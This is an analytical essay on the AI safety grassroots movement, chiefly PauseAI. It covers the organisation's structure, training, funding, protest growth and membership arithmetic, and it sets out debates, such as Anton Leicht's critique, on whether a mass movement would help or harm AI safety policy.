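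The national chapters form a federation. They all adopt the same mission statement, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which they can add to but not contradict. Each chapter decides almost everything else for itself. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the global communications director.

The global team licenses the PauseAI name to the chapters and can withdraw it. It also plans to take control of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, but had not finished by mid-2026. A chapter that started to campaign for something else could lose its name, domain and accounts, but its volunteers could continue under a new name.

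Ordinary members have much less formal power. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can advise the executive team through a council, but da Rui and Fournes don't describe members electing the leaders. Members can still leave or stop paying, which matters more to a chapter that depends on their money.

PauseAI looks a little like the old American federations of local clubs, but its money has mostly moved from the global body to the chapters. The global body raised the money and used it to start chapters and pay their staff. It covered all of PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year, until the chapters began raising their own money in 2026.

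### How PauseAI trains organisers

PauseAI wants each organiser to train others, so that it can grow without hiring someone for every new group. Under this plan, a chapter leader's main job is to teach volunteers to do the work and help the best of them become leaders. This fits Hahrie Han's definition of organising, and da Rui and Fournes cite both her research and the civil-rights organiser Ella Baker.

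They give the German chapter as an example of how a local group begins:

1. A possible leader comes forward, or the chapter finds one through effective altruism and AI safety communities.
2. A full-time volunteer travels to the city and helps with flyers and online publicity for a first event.
3. The new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter starts to track its progress.
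4. The chapter suggests topics and activities for meetings, and steps in if the leader has to go.

The last step deals with the problem that ended some of the early groups. But recruiting leaders through effective altruism will tend to bring in people who already know about AI safety, so a chapter that relied on it too much would add volunteers without reaching many new parts of the public.

PauseAI also runs training conferences called PauseCons. About 60 volunteers attended the first, in London in June 2025, and around 80 people from 15 countries attended the second, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks of the Brussels conference, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk.

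A co-founder of PauseAI Australia describes spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and then doing badly at the meeting. New volunteers there now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can join them at their first meeting or go in their place.

This approach is based partly on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil-rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. PauseAI's local groups are meant to create such ties among people who mostly start as strangers.

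PauseAI's evidence that the training works is mainly what people did soon afterwards. A more useful test would be how many volunteers trained in London and Brussels are still leading groups a year or two later. The early signs are encouraging, particularly in Germany, where the chapter gained another full-time organiser after the Brussels training and has briefed more than 40 members of the federal parliament.

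### Who pays for PauseAI?

PauseAI's total of less than $600,000 since 2023 averages at most $200,000 a year. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, more than 1,700 times as much. Fournes contrasts PauseAI's budget with that of the Future of Life Institute, which spent $17 million in 2024.

A few large gifts seem to have paid for most of PauseAI's work. Da Rui and Fournes do not name the donors in their appeal, but they want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". One volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, funded the Brussels conference.

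The undated roadmap also lists a Google advertising grant of $10,000 a month. Google, one of the companies whose work PauseAI wants to stop, gives nonprofits free search advertising through such grants. If PauseAI used the whole grant, the advertisements would be worth $120,000 a year, more than half its average annual spending.

The budget leaves out a lot of free labour. Besides Fournes's two years, a former software developer writes that he quit his job after the Brussels conference to volunteer full time. If PauseAI had five such volunteers and would otherwise have paid each $40,000 a year, their work would be worth another $200,000, as much as its entire spending. Volunteer labour is a strength, but it depends on people who can afford to go without a salary.

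PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its leaders published their appeal about four months earlier, and Coxon's resignation then brought a rush of new supporters only weeks before the money was due to run out. PauseAI UK organised its largest march in November, so at least one of the main chapters was still operating after October. The march is weaker evidence that the global body survived, because chapters now raise their own money and could continue for some time without it.

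### How many members would it take to replace the donors?

Da Rui and Fournes set out three annual budgets for PauseAI. The smallest, $300,000, would keep the executive team and two conferences a year. About $1 million would add two regional organisers and staff for operations, policy and fundraising, as well as money for new chapters, especially in Asia. With $3.5 million, PauseAI could employ senior lobbyists and five regional organisers, pay for advertising campaigns, and give chapters about ten times as much support.

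Suppose that members paid $60 a year, or $5 a month, and that all of it went to the global body.

| Annual budget | Members needed | Average per country, with 15 countries |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 5,000 | 333 |
| $1 million | 16,667 | 1,111 |
| $3.5 million | 58,333 | 3,889 |

At that rate, 100 French members would provide $6,000, or 2% of the smallest budget. The French chapter also pays its own staff, and $6,000 would cover one salary for only a month or two. Da Rui and Fournes call the chapter self-sustaining, which probably means that it raises its own money, much of it from larger gifts.

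The true number of members needed would be higher, because national chapters would want to keep some of the dues. If they kept half, the smallest budget would require 10,000 members and the largest about 117,000. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had about 100,000 national members at its height in the 1980s.

Members also leave. If a fifth left each year, an organisation with 16,667 members would have to recruit 3,333 people annually to stay the same size.

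The September surge makes the smallest budget, $300,000, look more achievable. Covering it would take 5,000 new members paying $60 a year, which is a quarter of the people who signed up to PauseAI UK if there were 20,000 of them, or a tenth if there were 50,000. Both rates seem high for people who may only have filled in an online form during an alarming week of news, but PauseAI would not need to replace all its donors at once.

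Higher dues would reduce the number of members needed. At $900 a year, the dues of a United Auto Workers member earning $30 an hour, 334 people could cover the smallest budget. Few people would give that much to a new campaign that does not negotiate their wages.

### Did 1,000 people march in November?

*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports that nearly 1,000 people, most of them young, marched in London from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on a small AI news site, reports around 1,000 people at a different march.

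The second report adds only a little confidence in the figure, because CiudadCCS does not say who counted the crowd and Mills may have repeated a number already in circulation. The date and organiser match, so there is little reason to doubt that the march happened or that it was much larger than earlier ones. But attendance could have been several hundred higher or lower than reported.

Turnout at the earlier march, in February 2026, is also uncertain. PauseAI UK and another British group, Pull the Plug, led it from OpenAI's London offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI UK estimated that 300 people took part, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. PauseAI UK's organisers acknowledge that people came and went, and that the crowd grew too large for anyone to see all of it at once.

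### How fast are the protests growing?

If attendance rose from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, it doubled about 1.7 times in about nine months, or roughly once every five months. PauseAI UK had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months from its protests since 2023, and called that estimate very rough.

PauseAI UK's organisers have imagined a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, which is a little over four years if each takes five months and almost six years if each takes seven.

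These dates depend heavily on the February count. About half of the marchers that day came with PauseAI and half with Pull the Plug, so one could also count only PauseAI's supporters and start from 150.

| People in February 2026 | Doubling time | When a march would reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| 150, PauseAI's approximate share | 3.3 months | 2029 |
| 300, PauseAI UK's estimate | 5.2 months | 2031 |
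| 500, Pull the Plug's estimate | 9 months | 2034 |

The main problem, which better counts would not solve, is that two protests can't show whether attendance keeps doubling or rises by a fixed number each time. A doubling curve and a straight line both fit any two rising numbers exactly. If PauseAI UK adds 700 marchers every nine months, it will take more than 1,000 years to reach a million.

The two marches also took place in different circumstances. One was a joint event with a group that campaigns on AI's present harms, and PauseAI UK organised the other. Between the marches, Coxon's resignation made AI front-page news. The resignation may have caused most of the increase in attendance, in which case attendance could level off or fall as press coverage declines.

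Turnout also depends on the organisers' effort. A PauseAI protest in London in February 2025 was smaller than expected from the trend, and the person who ran it says he was busy and put much less work into it. A group's protests may therefore grow for a while after it hires staff, even if public interest stays the same.

PauseAI UK's longer series of attendance figures is better evidence of growth than two marches, but it starts from a very small number. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told Foot that only he and one other person attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Two more attendees would have doubled the starting figure and reduced the growth since then by one doubling.

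Growth must also slow at some point. A million people is about one in 70 of the British population, and the people most worried about AI are likely to join first. Da Rui and Fournes accept that recruitment through friends will slow as it runs out of willing people, but they think PauseAI is nowhere near that point. They are probably right, given how few people have joined so far.

However, protests can become very large without steady doubling. The American nuclear freeze campaign went from a proposal to a rally of up to a million people in about two years. PauseAI UK's own scenario for a million marchers depends on an AI disaster that makes millions fear for their lives. A group waiting for such a moment needs enough trained organisers to handle the crowd, so the number of active volunteers may be a better measure of its readiness than the size of its last march.

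PauseAI UK had about 100 reliable volunteers in the spring of 2026, and its organisers would like 10,000 who each give at least five hours a month. They put the chance of reaching this before AI transforms society at about 20% with their existing staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff. Growing from 100 to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years if each doubling takes seven months.

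### PauseAI US

PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's separate organisation, is a 501(c)(3) charity that had three employees in mid-2026: Elmore, Felix De Simone and Alvaro Cuba. Much of its work is helping volunteers meet the staff of their members of Congress in their home districts.

PauseAI's totals should not include the staff and volunteers of the separate organisation that shares its name, but many people probably don't know that the two are separate. Policy strategist Dave Kasten objects that da Rui and Fournes say too little about how closely the organisations worked together at the start. Another reader argues that each will share the credit or blame for what the other does as long as they share a name.

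The separation also means that the federation has no chapter in the United States, where companies build most of the leading AI models. It has no organised presence in China or elsewhere in Asia either, though its leaders have begun to make contacts there. Its volunteers in Europe and Australia can ask their own governments to support a treaty, but they cannot vote against American senators who oppose it.

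### The smaller and newer groups

On 25 November 2026, Humans in Control founder Vael Gates published a survey of the field, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, with help from an anonymous co-author. Gates explains that most of the groups wrote their own entries and that nobody independently checked their claims. The survey is therefore a better guide to what the groups are trying to do than to how many supporters they have.

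Humans in Control was less than a year old by then, and Gates no longer worked in grassroots advocacy full time. A founder's departure is an early test of whether an organisation can train new leaders. The group trains volunteers in a similar way to PauseAI but works in the United States.

ControlAI has far more email supporters than PauseAI has volunteers, but its main work is lobbying, so it is only partly a grassroots group. Fournes says its budget is about ten times PauseAI's, which would be up to $2 million a year if he means average spending. He thinks collecting subscribers and signatures is useful but shallower than building local groups. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction is fair, since someone who reads a newsletter may never do anything else. Still, ControlAI can ask 100,000 readers to write to their representatives on the same day, which PauseAI cannot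 yet do. The two groups also work together in Germany.

Protest groups such as Stop the AI Race and StopAI are hard to compare with organisations that have formal members, because anyone can attend a demonstration without joining. Pictures of the crowd can also mislead. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March. AI-generated coverage of the protest showed a dense crowd and a woman screaming into a megaphone.

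Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK's partner in February, campaigns for citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would bind the British government. Its fundraiser seeks money from memberships, foundations and individual donors, according to its *About Us* page, a mixture common among older citizen groups. The group also helped organise another London march in December, so some people protesting against AI companies in Britain are not part of PauseAI's base.

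Firebell, a group suggested by Grace (2026) in *Memo*, was only a proposal in November 2026. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by talking to their families, writing to politicians, recruiting others, or ringing bells across a city at 8 p.m. every night. They would share ideas in a private forum, and a leaderboard might track who had recruited the most people.

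Firebell could grow quickly because joining would take little effort, but this would also make its membership figure a weak measure of commitment. Someone who only endorses the statement is closer to a petition signer. People who recruit friends or ring a bell every evening would form a real membership base, and Firebell would be more useful to other campaigns if it counted them separately.

Gates believes that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates also thinks that a shortage of money can make groups too cautious to attempt anything ambitious, and that new funding would be most useful within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups and could be expected to think so, but PauseAI's budget supports the claim that they have received very little. Whether they should receive more depends on what a larger movement would do.

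## Would a mass movement help AI safety or harm it?

A mass movement would probably help AI safety advocates block laws they oppose and get politicians' attention. Whether it would help them pass a good law is less clear, because many people agree that AI is moving too fast but don't agree on what to do about it. The researcher Anton Leicht warned in 2025 that other causes would outweigh safety in any popular coalition, and events in 2026 mostly support this. So far, there is less evidence for his warning that protesters would discredit the experts.

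### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he accepts that the public already wants AI regulation and that this helps safety advocates. But he objects to advocates and their donors deliberately building a movement on that support.

Leicht first argues that the right rules for AI keep changing because the technology does, while people join a movement for a definite demand, and a leader who later drops it can look like a traitor. If activists had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or around strict rules for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 calculations, he thinks their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. A think tank can rewrite its proposals in a week, which would be hard for a movement of thousands of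 volunteers.

Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety has no such measure, and nobody would see it if the risk of a catastrophe fell by half. A mass movement's leaders would therefore struggle to show their members that a new demand was working better than the old one.

Leicht's example of a successful movement with a fixed demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different complaints, and the UK Independence Party (UKIP) did badly after the campaign won. But the example is less clear than he suggests, because Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later built another party, Reform UK, which won 14% of the vote in 2024 with a campaign largely about immigration. A movement can evidently find a new demand, but that gives little reassurance to someone who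 wants a carefully drafted treaty.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, because few people will march over a technical argument about losing control of AI. Recruiters will have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies, and the people who join will keep those fears. If the leaders can't offer a clear safety demand, members will follow someone with a simpler message.

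Leicht also objects that donors' money could make real public support look bought. He argues that politicians don't care much about the votes of 5,000 activists, but treat the activists as a sign of what many other people think. If politicians learn that donors recruited the activists, they will stop seeing them as a sign of wider opinion, and may start to dismiss people whom nobody recruited. Leicht says Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety money in 2025 and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors.

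Finally, he worries that protesters could discredit the experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so they will judge it by its most visible advocates. A protester's bad behavior could then harm a think tank that had nothing to do with it, especially if both have the same funder.

Leicht would rather see several narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. He praises Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

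He was wrong to call the push for a movement "well-funded", at least in the case of PauseAI, with its tiny budget.

### Who defeated the moratorium?

Leicht argues that public support works best when nobody has manufactured it. The main evidence is a Senate vote in July 2025. Donald Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's first version of the moratorium applied to states that wanted a share of additional federal broadband money.

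The provision's opponents were a very mixed group:

- 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.
- More than 140 civil society groups, which the nonprofit Demand Progress organised, and on the right the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists both.
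- Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes.

If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could remove it by joining them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the most likely to do so, but on the Sunday before the vote she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas. The compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses.

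According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the think tank LawAI published an analysis that night showing that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office the same day.

Davis had already gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He later told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with senators. That would average 90 per senator, more than the number of calls any Michigan legislator received in Bergan and Cole's experiment. But the count is Davis's own, and three contacts per person is less impressive than 9,000 separate callers.

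Blackburn abandoned the compromise and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a participant who said everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". The fight was over a few Republican votes, and the margin was so large because the moratorium's supporters gave up, so it doesn't measure how many senators the public had persuaded.

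Leicht is right that AI safety groups did not create most of this opposition. He says PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. The governors and attorneys general were elected and were defending their own powers, so it would have been absurd to call them a front for Dustin Moskovitz.

But Bannon and Davis prompted the phone calls by telling a large audience what to ask for and whom to call. Unlike a new AI safety group, they already had an audience, which had formed for other reasons long before anyone proposed the moratorium. LawAI's analysis also gave opponents a specific reason to reject the compromise, so expert work and popular pressure probably reinforced each other.

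The episode is good evidence that voters can help stop an AI law. It is weak evidence that they can help write one, because artists, governors and people who fear human extinction could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it.

### PauseAI's case for a movement

PauseAI's leaders, Da Rui and Fournes, think a treaty to pause AI needs five things: visible public support, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major governments, a detailed, ready-to-use plan, and people who can turn a sudden event into political action. They leave the experts and the plan mainly to other organisations and want PauseAI to supply the rest.

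Their explanation of why politicians wait draws on Fournes's earlier career in finance. Fund managers who lose money can blame the market if everyone else did too, but may lose clients if they were alone. Similarly, a politician who takes an unusual position and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame. A large group of concerned voters makes the position look less unusual, and therefore less risky.

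PauseAI also wants its organisers in place before a crisis. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler to describe an event that suddenly brings far more people than usual into a movement. The moment may pass in weeks, which is too little time to recruit and train organisers.

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, gives some support to this view. Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, thinks the public doesn't yet attach enough importance to AI. Large majorities are worried about it, but it isn't one of their top concerns. Wiblin adds that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If so, even a modest number of letters could matter, since each one records a warning.

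A reader of PauseAI's appeal raised a strong counterexample to the claim that politicians act only under public pressure. In 2026 the US administration banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, without visible public demand. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without such pressure. A later president could reverse a ban like this one, and Fournes now claims only that a lasting international agreement needs public pressure, because it must survive changes of government and years of lobbying.

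It is more plausible that an international moratorium on AI would need a strong constituency. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, did not need one, but they think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing. That seems right, though those potential gains also make it harder for any constituency to win.

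Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was close to the kind of moment PauseAI had been preparing for. Lawmakers began to call for regulation, and Johnston reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the most advanced AI. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups. But one employee's posts, and the news coverage that followed, seem to have moved public opinion further than three years of organising had. The Trump administration also rejected calls for a slowdown. PauseAI's theory will look better if the people who joined that autumn are still pressing their governments in a year.

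### Do PauseAI's safeguards answer Leicht?

PauseAI has thought about several of these dangers, and da Rui and Fournes list the ways they think their movement could fail. The table lists PauseAI's main safeguards beside Leicht's objections.

| Leicht's objection | PauseAI's safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy must change while movements hold to fixed demands | One stable demand, a pause by treaty, with other organisations working out the details | Members may reject a better policy that isn't a pause |
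| Other causes take over | A charter and code of conduct, and a licence to use the name that the global body can revoke | It can take away a chapter's name but not its people |
| Donor money makes real support look bought | Diverse sources of funding, as an aim | PauseAI still relies on a few large gifts |
| Protesters discredit experts | Nonviolence, and a promise to disown anyone who advocates violence | Outsiders may not know who belongs to PauseAI |

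The single demand is a better answer than Leicht allows. A call for a treaty doesn't specify a model or an amount of computing power, so it has not gone out of date as a GPT-4 limit would have. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. However, Fournes also argues that a precise demand protects the movement from capture. It can do that only if members refuse to give it up, and they may then refuse even when their own leaders want to replace it with something better.

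The charter and the licence deal with a chapter that changes its message, but they do less about members who never cared much about that message. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. He says the chapter manages this by always bringing its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

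His estimate is one organiser's impression of one small chapter, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. PauseAI's recruitment could also increase the share of members who put other concerns ahead of extinction. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about work to start a conversation about catastrophe. Suppose a chapter has 100 members, half of whom put extinction first, and the campaign brings in another 100, of whom 20 put extinction first and 80 care mainly about jobs. The share who put extinction first would fall from 50% to 35%.

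Arguments about jobs may be a poor way to recruit activists. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested, in several countries, competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action, and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The study did not test warnings about extinction, which could work differently.

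PauseAI already faces complaints that it plays down its central concern. One supporter who went to the London march in February 2026 wrote that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. The same person disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim, made in the movement's fundraising appeal, that people who came because of AI's present harms were won over to a pause at the assembly afterwards. According to this supporter, the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march and nobody at the assembly changed their mind. This is one attendee's memory, but a movement worried about drift should want a better record of what happened.

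Some critics also fear that public pressure will produce a regulator that the largest AI companies learn to control. They compare it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency set up to regulate the railways. Another person replied that any attempt at regulation carries this danger, whether or not a movement asks for it. PauseAI has one small example of members catching such a problem. When a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, an organiser with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies might use them to look responsible without changing much.

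Nonviolence does not rule out personal attacks, a milder form of the fourth problem. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist, accuses Holly Elmore of PauseAI US of personally attacking him and others in the field. A colleague of Elmore's defended her for confronting people who join AI companies, and another reader thought her posts were mostly useful. PauseAI's leaders cannot use their licence to settle the matter, because PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

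### When do radicals help moderates?

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's radicals change how much support its moderates get. Radicals may increase that support by making moderates look reasonable by comparison, or reduce it by discrediting the whole cause.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests usually reduce support for the movements that use them. In six experiments, about 3,400 participants read about or watched protests for causes such as animal rights. They supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property than when its members protested more mildly.

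Two of the same researchers then studied how such protests affect other groups in the movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of a second group from the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group was. When it used radical tactics, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison and so gained support. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

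A real campaign produced a similar result. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing gantries above it. In surveys of about 1,400 British people from before and after the protests (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have grown more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else that month could have contributed.

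These results are consistent if people can tell the groups apart, so that the radicals lose support while a separate moderate group can gain some. They give little reason to expect a gain for a moderate group that shares a name, staff or donors with the radicals, because the public may treat the two as one. This is one of the best points in Leicht's 2025 argument. The research may also apply poorly to a cause that is new to most people, since they have to know that the moderates exist before they can prefer them.

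PauseAI makes a radical demand but pursues it through emails and peaceful marches. The 2022 experiments suggest that such a group should do little to make moderate AI safety groups look better, and its mild tactics should also keep it from doing them much harm. The groups that might produce a significant flank effect are those that block doors or break the law, and PauseAI says it won't ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

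Some experts already seem to be keeping the two sides separate. According to Fournes, people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. PauseAI has fewer famous supporters as a result, but this separation may be what lets a moderate benefit.

### How have Leicht's predictions fared?

The prediction that other causes would outweigh safety looks correct. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Their bill did not define "safe" or discuss how to reach an international treaty, and Transformer concluded that safety advocates were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also found little in common among striking Hollywood writers, people fighting a local data centre and researchers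 who write about superintelligence.

Coalitions of this kind are uncomfortable for their members too. At a Humans First town hall, the group's Left Coalition Director, Alexander McCoy, said he had made "weird bedfellows" in the campaign against AI companies. Another Humans First organiser had praised Senator Blackburn's AI plans. Spitfire News questions whether people on the left should trust her, because she has suggested that a child-safety bill she sponsors would keep children from information about being transgender.

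But nobody took over a safety movement in 2026. Safety advocates joined politicians who already had their own causes and voters, and PauseAI kept its original demand. Leicht was right about who would have the most influence in a broad coalition, but it is harder to say whether safety advocates would have had more influence outside it.

As he expected, opponents said that public concern was bought. The accusation spread widely after Coxon's resignation, and the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But these critics mostly targeted donors, research groups and former AI company employees. David Sacks had made the same charge a year earlier, when the grassroots groups were even smaller, so advocates evidently face it even if they don't build a movement.

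The accusation also hasn't made public concern about AI disappear. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. The polls can't show whether the accusation made politicians take the public less seriously, which was Leicht's main fear.

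The evidence on experts is mixed. Leicht points out that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the Sanders bill within hours of its introduction, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". But in May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for something milder, urging the president in a letter to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). There is no evidence that protests for a pause caused the letter, but they did not stop conservatives from backing a demand that many safety experts would share.

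Leicht still held this view in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), where he argues that a broad coalition would pass the easy part of a pause before an election and leave the treaty for later. Development would then move to countries with less democratic control, which he thinks is worse than no pause. He also argues that the radical flank effect doesn't apply, because no moderates are proposing a gentler version of the same idea.

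That last argument is weaker than the rest. In the same essay, Leicht predicts that lawmakers will condemn the data centre moratorium to show that their own AI proposals are reasonable. If those proposals include testing or transparency rules, the radical flank would help moderates, even if the lawmakers dislike the radicals and borrow nothing from them.

The essay also rests on his view that AI development is going unusually well because private companies in democracies are leading it, so a pause risks giving up a good position. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that he treats a pause as a new random draw from a fixed set of possible futures. That is a fair description of a pause by only one country, since others could take the lead. A treaty that kept the same companies and countries in the lead would put that position at little risk.

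In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht wrote that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail". He accepted that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, can't pass without strong public interest. He also accepted that safety advocates had influenced what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez said about AI, and admitted that this "sounds a lot like success", but he thought the resulting bill was unsound and had almost no chance of passing.

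Both essays were published before AI became front-page news in September. In April, Leicht advised keeping technical safety rules out of the public argument for as long as possible, so that experts and companies could compromise quietly. That advice is much harder to follow now. If the public is going to argue about AI anyway, the useful question is whether any group taking part will be organised around catastrophic risk.

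### The problem with donor-started movements

A mass movement is supposed to show that voters support the experts, but someone has to pay its first organisers before any members pay dues. If the donors who already pay the experts also pay the organisers, opponents can say that the same few people are funding both, and the movement becomes another reason to doubt that the public cares.

Publishing the donors' names would show that the group was not hiding who funded it, but it would not show that members could overrule the donors.

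A donor could make that possible by agreeing in advance to phase out its funding. Suppose a group needs $300,000 a year and its members pay $60 each. A donor might cover the whole budget in the first year, then reduce the grant by $75,000 annually, spending $750,000 in total. The group would need 1,250 paying members in the second year, 2,500 in the third and 5,000 in the fifth, when the grant ended. If it failed to find them, everyone would learn that it didn't have enough support.

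The members would also need real power, such as electing the board and approving the budget. PauseAI's safeguards against drift mostly strengthen the centre, which conflicts with the wish to look independent. If about half the members care more about other harms, as the Australian director believes, letting them choose the leaders could change what the group campaigns for. If the leaders prevent that, critics can reasonably ask whom the group represents.

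It would also help if the movement's early donors did not also fund the think tanks. A scandal in the movement or at a think tank would then do less damage to the other, and a legislator who heard the same request from both would have better reason to treat them as separate. Donors could also start as the Voter Education Project did in the 1960s, mostly by paying for work that local people were already doing.

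Opponents would still call such a group a front, because the accusation is easy to make. But anyone could check the accounts and see who paid and who voted. The donors might find it hardest to accept that members who really controlled the group could campaign against companies in which the donors own shares.

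## Could unions, churches and local campaigns supply the members?

Unions, churches and local campaigns have far more members than AI safety groups could recruit from scratch, but so far they have mostly contributed their leaders' signatures. When their members do protest about AI, they usually want to protect jobs, patients, children or the place where they live. They could win many of these fights without making an AI catastrophe less likely.

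### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans to discuss AI. They included conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives and progressives who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). The participants who spoke to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited them.

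FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, said she had seen companies dominate other conferences because of their size and money. In 2017 FLI had invited people from the industry, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed its earlier principles for AI research.

The group published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Seven of its 33 principles concern human control of AI. One of the seven would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports it and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Most of the other principles deal with children, monopolies, privacy, the sharing of wealth and companies' legal liability. At least 94% of the people at the meeting approved each position.

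The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, as well as PauseAI and ControlAI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed. The AFL-CIO is a separate body and did not sign, although FLI at first told reporters that it had.

FLI convened the meetings and helped with the drafting. Its announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), does not mention who paid for the meetings. FLI probably did, since it sent the invitations and could easily afford it after Vitalik Buterin's gift. It was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The Declaration's website sends people who want to join the movement to that campaign's mailing list, so their names go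 to a donor-funded institute rather than to a union or a church.

### What is a signature worth?

The AFT has about 1.8 million members and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000, by the unions' own counts. If 1% of the AFT's members agreed to phone their legislators about AI, that would be 18,000 people. PauseAI had perhaps 1,500 committed supporters, and probably fewer, before the surge of September 2026. If each AFT member gave $1, the total would be three times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

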